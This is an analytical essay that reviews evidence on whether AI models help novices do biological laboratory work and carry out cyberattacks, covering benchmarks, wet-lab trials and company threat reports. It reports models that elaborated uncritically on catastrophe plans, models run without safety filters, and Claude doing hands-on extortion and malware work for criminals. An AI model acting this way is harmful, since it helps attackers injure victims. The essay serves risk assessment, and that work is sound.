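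The longest task, which allowed up to 13 hours, is the exception to the general pattern. Novices with only the internet scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect AI didn't help because nobody had to find the right source. If they are right, much of the benefit of AI on such tasks may come from finding and sorting information. The result also supports Brent and McKelvey's view that untrained people can accomplish a lot with good written sources, though weakly, because only about 15 people did the task, they had technical backgrounds, and the instructions accidentally left out a section.

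### Models that did better alone

On most task sets that allowed a comparison, the best model alone did better than novices with AI help. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. The novices apparently discarded correct answers or failed to ask for them.

This counts against the idea that AI and a human make a good team, though it may be temporary. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better, and people can learn to defer. The same people might therefore gain more from a newer model even if they learned nothing about biology.

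The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers think that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the exam's questions were online in full, and a few participants found some of them, so the result may partly reflect good searching.

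In the study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This probably means that the models of mid-2025 answered most of the questions, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. AI software produced it by sorting participants' notes, and the same software recorded model refusals for 22% of the participants in the condition without AI.

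### Troubleshooting as a stand-in for experience

One of the eight task sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that Moulange cites against the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier. SecureBio says the test's 322 questions cover the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge needed for practical virology work. The methods they cover could be useful for both research and misuse, but SecureBio left out openly hazardous material.

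Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A person or model must select every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Novices with only the internet scored 5%, so they may have done little better than random guessing.

OpenAI uses such questions because it considers learning laboratory work one of the main bottlenecks for novices, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Troubleshooting is a sensible thing to test in people because somebody who can explain why a procedure failed has usually performed it many times and seen it fail in several ways. A virologist's score is therefore a rough sign of practical skill as well as knowledge. A model can give the same explanation without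 having performed the procedure, so its score measures only knowledge.

| Who took the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Virologists, on their own specialties | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| Novices with models of mid-2025 | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, test version of April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI |
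| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

The novices answered only a sample of 60 questions, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the others. Still, the gap between novices with AI and the models of 2026 is large. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later GPT-5.5, outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Scores changed little for the rest of the year. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of problem, or many of the questions they still get wrong may have answers that virologists would dispute.

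Results on other tests are more mixed. When OpenAI asked Astra how to fix errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile. On a similar test using unpublished procedures from scientists' own work, Astra scored 48% and the comparable expert scored 36%. Both tests required written answers instead of multiple choice, so the format doesn't explain Astra's poor result on published procedures.

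A model's score also doesn't measure how much it helps an amateur, because safeguards can limit its answers. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking to test versions of GPT-5.5, which often discussed concepts but withheld practical detail. SecureBio thinks this probably limits how much the model helps novices, while experienced people may still benefit from high-level direction. So a safeguard that works as intended could leave AI more useful to a trained group than to an amateur.

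An amateur might instead use a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's external filters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, Beam, which scored among the highest on the text-only part of the virology test. Reflection AI cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

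### Plans with fatal mistakes

An attacker needs a whole plan without a fatal mistake, not just correct answers to individual questions. To test whether AI helps with this, AI companies have people write long plans, which experts grade. The published results are hard to interpret, partly because the companies withhold details that could help an attacker.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, suspect that this isn't the only reason. They cite Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic would have considered the additional risk significant if the model multiplied that score by five, to 125%. That score is impossible if the maximum is 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

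In an Anthropic trial from late 2025, biologists with PhD-level training who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave similar biologists, none with expertise in weapons or defense, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology task. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

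The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview earned about 64% of the available points, while the six with only the internet earned about 37%. The Mythos Preview group still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten biologists who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two critical failures, so none of the protocols would have worked. Five protocols that the model produced by itself averaged 4.0, which again suggests that the humans added little.

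A plan can get most things right and still be useless. An average of 4.3 failures out of a possible 18 means getting about 76% of the critical points right. If the failures were independent, fewer than one protocol in 100 would avoid all of them (0.76^18). Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Under the same assumption, cutting the average from 4.3 to 1.8 would raise the share of flawless protocols about twentyfold, but only to about 15% (0.9^18). Real mistakes probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make a flawless one more likely than these estimates.

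Anthropic also asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophe with the same model's help. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. Several graders noticed that the model had elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. This problem is worse for novices, who presumably have more unworkable ideas.

Two months later Anthropic ran a similar trial of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages and the least in obtaining and producing an agent. Every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls the teams non-experts, but it also describes the trial as one for teams that combine a subject expert, an expert in using AI and someone with operational skills. A team like that is closer to a small organization than to a lone amateur.

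A defensive exercise comes closest to testing people in the position of Endo, the trained virologist whom Aum put in charge of bacteria. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and had them design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outscored all three teams with one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the teams with specialists were slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams those were. Results from so few teams could easily change, but they suggest that a model can supply much of what a trained biologist doesn't know about a neighboring specialty, at least when the task is to write a document.

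### Knowing, noticing and doing

Ho and Berg think that a low score on these tests would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. A right answer to a practical problem shows that a person or model can solve it on paper, but someone in a laboratory also has to notice the problem and carry out the solution.

Novices may not even learn the material that a model helps them answer questions about. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants wrote that they had been finding answers more than learning the underlying biology, although others felt they had come to understand it. The researchers did not report retesting participants without the models, which could have shown how much they had learned. A lack of understanding may hardly matter for someone who always has a model at hand, but it matters more when that person has to decide what to ask.

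A written question helps a novice most with noticing the problem, because whoever wrote it has already seen that something was wrong, chosen the relevant details and described them. A novice may be unable to do this.

Novices also have trouble noticing when the model is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of those with AI tried to verify its output, but when they said they were completely certain, they scored an average of only about 45%. People without AI were even more overconfident, averaging about 35%. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward.

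Accepting everything the model suggests may therefore be a good strategy for a test but a poor one for a project. It raises a novice's average score, because the model is right more often than the novice is. But in a long procedure, it also means accepting any mistake by the model that would make the whole project fail.

Users' own reports of how much a model helped are unreliable for the same reason. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, which would favor amateurs. Anthropic acknowledges one expert's caution that this might partly be because people outside their own field don't recognize the model's errors. In chemistry, however, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 found that the model was more useful to people with more scientific expertise, although non-experts also did significantly better with it than with the internet alone.

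No written test measures hands-on skill. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol for its virology task would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out. Ho and Berg agree that text-based tests miss physical skill, but they think skeptics may exaggerate its importance, because virologists don't seem to consider it a much bigger obstacle than other parts of the work. They add that these tests barely cover access to a well-equipped laboratory, which an amateur would need however good the advice was.

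Zhang and colleagues likewise leave open whether their results carry over to physical work. Trials by the research organization Active Site and by Los Alamos National Laboratory have begun to test that question.

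## Laboratory trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempt tasks in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It gave 77 of them AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks.

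This is the largest public trial of AI's effect on novices' practical skill. Its result is very different from the fourfold gain Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks with models of about the same age. But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out that AI helped a fair amount.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in biological fields. The 127 who took an abstract reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. The participants were therefore closer to the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, who have a basic technical background, than to complete beginners. They were probably more capable than most lone attackers.

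All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to a group. Over the next eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and read forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked this group's access to AI tools. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions.

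The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no procedure, so they had to work out what to do, find the right equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try as often as they liked. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

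Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples from both groups, so the scientists who judged them did not know who had used AI. The researchers also registered their main measure of success in advance, which kept them from choosing whichever result looked most interesting afterward. Active Site's summary gives the success rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues add the ratios and their uncertainty.

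| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

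The P value for the core sequence was 0.759. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well in about 76% of such trials, so the result gives no sign that AI helped people finish. For growing cells, the P value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at growing cells (P = 0.025). This is the best evidence in the trial that AI helped with a whole task. It is weaker than the P value suggests because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons, and excluding people with poor attendance can make the two groups less alike.

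### What the numbers allow

Because completions were rare, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They did this analysis after the planned one proved uninformative, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

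If 20% of novices succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that about 28% succeed with it, with an interval of 15% to 52%. AI could therefore have made novices slightly worse, had no effect or more than doubled their success rate. If the model's assumptions are sound, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all and only about a 2.5% probability that it multiplied success by more than 2.62.

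Amodei estimated that, as of mid-2025, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas. A doubling is well within the interval, but a tripling is outside it. The roughly fourfold gain on written tasks is also outside it, though both results could be right because answering a question correctly is quite different from completing a physical task.

Absolute gains matter more for estimating how many extra people could do harm. On the core sequence, the AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. In Righetti's epidemic scenario, AI enables another 10% of technical graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A gain that large lies outside the interval, even though the virus in the trial was simpler than influenza. Mid-2025 models probably did not provide the gain in Righetti's scenario, at least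 to novices with eight weeks to work.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

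Success was also concentrated in a few people. Across both groups, 26 participants assembled the DNA and 23 produced the virus. If those successes had been unrelated, about four people would have managed both, but nine completed the whole core sequence. Some participants were evidently much more capable or persistent than others. Those who did better on the reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the researchers found no sign that AI helped low scorers more than high scorers. The average for all novices may therefore be a poor guide to the few who are most likely to succeed.

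### Further along, but often wrong

People with AI got further even when they did not finish a task. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally completed the first four. A separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

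The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. If missing know-how mostly causes delay, as Dennis argued, a tool that saves six days in eight weeks could keep some people from giving up. However, the researchers found no significant difference in speed for the core sequence as a whole.

The models misled people most on the DNA assembly task. They often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had no easy way to check these answers. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. This is a small real-life example of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concern that a non-expert may be unable to spot a critical error.

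Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than text does. That is plausible, but the comparison may slightly understate how helpful AI was. Participants could use models from three companies and may have split their votes among them, while YouTube had no close rival among video sites.

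Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so the researchers attribute the change to the models' limits. Another possible reason is that the hardest tasks came later, when the AI group had already made the easy gains.

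About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can show a model what a novice fails to describe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could judge the health of cells from their appearance. The trial does little to settle this, because although participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, those who were struggling may have uploaded more.

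### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people thought the trial confirmed that the need for tacit knowledge protects against amateurs. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They and a colleague had gone back to the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had failed at assembling DNA.

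Before starting the lab work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and how, which can be done entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the handwork itself was as high as 41%, almost twice the 21% calculated from the original count of 56.

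If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people in the AI group would have assembled the DNA, which is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided or noticed the models' mistakes may also have been better at the manual lab work. Still, even half of that improvement would have put the AI group clearly ahead instead of slightly behind.

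Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond much better to badly written questions. They expect future trials to find larger gains. The evidence for this is good where people failed because they got a wrong answer, but weaker where they had the right answer and still failed, as 17 of the 29 did.

A week earlier, SecureBio researchers had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) that people rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. They write that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Active Site's trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, although laboratories have traditionally taught this skill in person. Hong and colleagues say this result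 challenges the assumption that such work is hard for novices. But learning one foundational technique is much easier than learning enough of them for a project. Only about 6% of participants could combine three basic skills in eight weeks, even with everything they needed already in the room.

### Experts expected more

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its outcome. They were 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it.

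The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. They greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI. Similarly, the former weapons scientist whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed thought at first that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists were closer on AI's relative contribution, since their medians imply an increase of a third, almost exactly the trial's combined estimate for the core sequence.

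Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, including by laboratory accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. This seems a reasonable response to a trial that removed some of the evidence for a large effect but didn't show that there was no effect.

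The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts predate the SecureBio and RAND analysis, and they look low if wrong advice caused so many of the failures. If the effect were much larger, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

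### A laboratory that no amateur has

An amateur would usually face much harder conditions than these participants did. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, paid participants for their time and gave them safety training. They did not have to buy supplies discreetly, hide their work or worry about the police. The tasks were also separate exercises, and assembling DNA was simpler than normal. Completing the core sequence therefore did not show that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a real project.

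These advantages applied to both groups, so they raised the success rates more than they distorted the comparison. They may also have hidden some of AI's value, since a model might help someone plan a laboratory or find cheaper equipment, which the trial did not measure. But a model might also be of little use to someone without money or private space, even if its advice on technique was good.

Other conditions made the work harder than it would be for a determined amateur. The participants had at most 156 hours and could not study between sessions, while someone with a year to spare could make many more attempts. They also could not ask other people for advice, whereas a real amateur can post a carefully worded question on a forum or befriend a biology student. Many had little experience getting good answers from a model. Those who used the models more did not do significantly better, but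 the data were too sparse to rule out a considerable benefit from heavy use.

Participants worked alone, which matters for the comparison with organized groups. About 6% of them completed the core sequence. If ten such people had each tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 46% (1 − 0.94^10), and they could have done better by dividing the tasks according to ability. So recruiting nine more novices could raise the chance of success almost eightfold, far more than the estimated effect of giving one novice AI. A secret group can't recruit as freely as a trial can, and each new member might go to the police. Even so, the calculation suggests that AI of this quality was a poor substitute for colleagues.

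### Ten people at Los Alamos

The other public trial comparing AI with the internet was much smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each had two attempts at getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that took three days.

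On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all three days. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A laboratory test then found the protein in samples from two of the three and three of the four. A person can therefore complete the procedure without producing detectable protein, so counting completed steps can overstate success.

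The scientists also gave brief help to people who got stuck. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find out what goes wrong, but it makes the final totals a poor measure of what either group could have done without that help.

Watching the volunteers was more informative than counting their successes. In an earlier version of the exercise, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Some found its questions distracting and struggled to point the camera at their work. The o1 model seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

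Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials should focus on describing how AI helps or hinders people, rather than depend on tests of statistical significance. They would split a task into segments and let people go on to the next one after failing. That would have helped in Active Site's trial, where people who never grew healthy cells could not attempt to make the virus. Careful observation can show that a model refers to buttons that don't exist, or that a participant used the wrong pieces of DNA, but it can't measure how many more novices would succeed with the model's help. A company needs that number to decide whether a model has passed its threshold.

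They also note that a trial has to match the kind of attacker it is meant to represent. They had their volunteers work alone to represent lone individuals, and they say that AI's effect on groups needs separate study. Neither their trial nor Active Site's compared groups with individuals.

### Trials are slower than models

Luca Righetti, a senior author of both the Active Site trial and the earlier estimate of epidemic risk, drew lessons from the trial in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so they cannot wait for an eight-week trial. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker written tests in between.

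This would leave a model in use for months before anyone knew how much it helped novices. Righetti thinks that may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later. This approach would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. Righetti also wants safeguards to be ready before a trial shows they are needed, since building them can take months.

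Money is less of an obstacle to such a trial than the shortage of people who can run one. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Most of that cost is fixed, so testing another model on the same participants' tasks would be fairly cheap. But the trial also took four people with the necessary skills more than a year of work.

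Righetti acknowledges that trials can be misleading too. Their results depend on both what a model can do and how well people use it, and users may improve after a trial ends. He does not know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. He also stresses that this one tested only one danger, that AI could help novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

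Published hands-on trials have mostly tested novices, so the comparison with trained people rests on weaker evidence. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Novices' lack of skill is therefore probably not the only reason for the gap between written and physical work. The report does not establish whether a researcher or a beginner gains more from the same model.

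### What newer models add

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own hands-on studies but has published few details. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, these internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. This finding is compatible with Active Site's result, though it sounds more alarming. Some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and about as many succeeded without it. The institute's finding would be much more informative with success rates for a comparison group.

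AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer described this as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the share. AISI also usefully checked its scoring by having selected procedures tried in a laboratory, but this doesn't show that the novices who wrote them could have carried them out.

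Recent company tests examine what models can do without a novice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a November test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much of a simulated laboratory project as it could. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments, including failed ones. These tasks are closer to what a stuck novice needs help with than tidy written questions are, but the novice would still have to produce the data and act on the answer.

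Repeating Active Site's trial with these models would most directly test whether better advice is enough. Based on the reanalysis, novices with newer models should do much better at assembling DNA if bad advice was the main obstacle. If the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill, most of them should now fail at the manual steps instead.

Automation could make that distinction less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) points out that such a system can reduce the practical skill its user needs while depending on the skill of others. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and intervened when equipment failed. It worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not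 with living cells or animals, and its builders did not measure how much it would help a novice. For now, the amateurs who could benefit most from such a laboratory would need an organization to provide it.

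## Computer crime when skill was the limit

Nobody needs a laboratory to break into a computer network, and easy targets have long been plentiful. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which two criminals hired a programmer to find out which credentials from a leaked list still worked. More than 100,000 did, and the pair ranked the organizations they could now access by the popularity of their websites and chose the ride-hailing company Uber. They had used only one other set of credentials when they were caught, so more than 99.99% of the working credentials went unused.

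Sanabria, who advises companies on security, concludes that there were too few attackers for the number of easy targets. The pair were limited more by time than by skill, since they paid someone for the skill they lacked. Many of the unused credentials probably also led to companies with little worth stealing.

Software flaws are similarly abundant. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted more than 40,000 new flaws published in 2025. Attackers exploited 422 of them, about 1%, according to CyberScoop.

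A larger supply of flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the number of flaws attackers exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026 and didn't keep pace with the number published. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers seem to be getting faster, but they still exploit far fewer flaws than are published.

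None of these figures shows how much of the gap is due to missing skill. An attacker with one reliable way in has little reason to learn others, many flaws are in obscure software, and the figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. But Sanabria is probably right that having few criminals per target once protected ordinary companies. AI could weaken that protection by helping existing criminals attack more targets, or by enabling people who couldn't attack anyone before. Victims might not notice the difference, but only the newcomers would be getting help with missing skill.

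### Borrowed skill

Long before chatbots, people who couldn't write attack software could run other people's. Security professionals call them script kiddies. In late 2010, supporters of the activist movement Anonymous used a free program to help overwhelm PayPal's website with traffic. Running the program took no skill, but it didn't hide its users' identities, and the FBI arrested 14 people over the attack the following summer.

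Ready-made software could also reach a huge number of victims. In 2016 three skilled young Americans wrote Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices that still had their factory passwords. After they published the code, other people ran their own versions without needing to be skilled themselves.

Criminals could rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer supplied the software, usually with a website for collecting the money, and took a cut of each ransom. The renter had to break into the victim's network and commonly kept 70% or 80% of the ransom, which suggests that breaking in was the scarcer skill. A renter who couldn't break in could buy access from another criminal. So an amateur with money and contacts could assemble an attack from rented parts, but had to depend on something close to an organization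 and trust criminal suppliers.

Rented tools worked as long as the victim's network resembled the ones their makers had in mind. When it didn't, an amateur might see an error message, or nothing at all, and not know whether the victim had fixed the flaw, the tool was set up wrongly or someone had already raised the alarm. Choosing what to do next takes what Kenney called mētis, practical judgment about a particular situation, which a buyer doesn't get with a tool from a criminal forum.

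### Help at which stage, and for whom

*Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, divided the question of how much AI helps attackers by attack stage and type of attacker. An average figure would hide most of the differences between them. The division made sense in 2024, when a criminal might have a model write a convincing email and then do everything else by hand. It is still useful because the stages of an attack depend on one another. Someone who gets help with nine stages and is stuck on the tenth may earn nothing, and help with a stage that free tools already covered adds little.

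*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used the company's Claude models to develop malicious software or other tools, and about 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% had used them to move between machines inside a victim's network, where an attacker has to respond to whatever they find. AI therefore helped most of these users with stages of an attack for which amateurs could already borrow tools.

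The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), so it accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More low- and mid-skill users were asking for help during live break-ins, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

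The weak correlation is limited evidence about how much skill matters. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded, and it doesn't compare what people did with what they could have done without AI. Anthropic also chose accounts with enough recorded activity to analyze, so the sample probably left out unskilled users who got nowhere and gave up after a few questions, but included those who did something alarming. Leaving out those who gave up makes skill look less important than it is.

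### Amateurs with a model

Most of the evidence about individual cases comes from companies with something to sell or defend. Anthropic, Google and Amazon all sell access to AI models, and Google and Amazon also sell security services. If attackers sound formidable, a company's models look capable and its defenses look necessary. It also has reason to stress that it caught them. Each company sees only part of an operation, and attackers careless enough to get caught are probably overrepresented in the evidence.

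Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a ransomware seller in Britain who sold packages for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix complicated problems without Claude. With its help, the seller produced software that Anthropic considered capable and that included features for evading security products. A few years earlier, someone with so little skill would have been a customer in this market. But the report describes advertisements on criminal forums and no attacks by buyers, so it's unclear whether anyone collected a ransom using the software.

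The other people in the August report who clearly lacked skill were North Korean IT workers. Their government places them in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, to earn money for its weapons programs. It used to train them for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic found workers who seemed unable to write code, fix bugs or send a professional email without Claude. In one of its reconstructed examples, the user asks what a smiley means. These workers still held engineering jobs and satisfied their employers.

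These workers were amateurs, but the gain went largely to an organized group. North Korea already had the scheme and a use for the money, and AI removed much of the need to train workers. Comparing amateurs with organizations can obscure this, because an organization can recruit amateurs and give each of them a model.

Anthropic inferred what these people couldn't do from what they asked. That is risky because many competent programmers ask a model to do work they could do themselves, and some of these users may just have been lazy. Laziness is a less convincing explanation for the IT workers, who asked about smileys and basic software.

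The same report describes an extortionist who may have attacked at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude did much of the hands-on work, decided which data to take and estimated how much each victim could pay. Anthropic doesn't describe the operator as unskilled, and he or she had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience. The case is therefore better evidence that AI saves labor than that it replaces skill. The pair behind the Uber breach had used two of their 100,000 openings when they were caught, while this operator was extorting about four victims a week.

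Anthropic's report also describes clearly skilled attackers. A Russian-speaking developer knew Windows internals well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. An operator whose methods resembled those of Chinese state groups used Claude for nine months to attack telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. Both could presumably have done much of this without AI, though more slowly.

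*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a much fuller account of where an amateur got stuck. It describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that took over more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, about 15 a day. AWS rated the operator's own skill as low to medium, enough to run standard tools and automate routine tasks. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login check, so the operator didn't need to exploit a flaw in the product to get in.

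The operator used at least two commercial AI models to write software and detailed attack plans. AWS thinks that so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team, though the software was crude and broke easily in unusual conditions.

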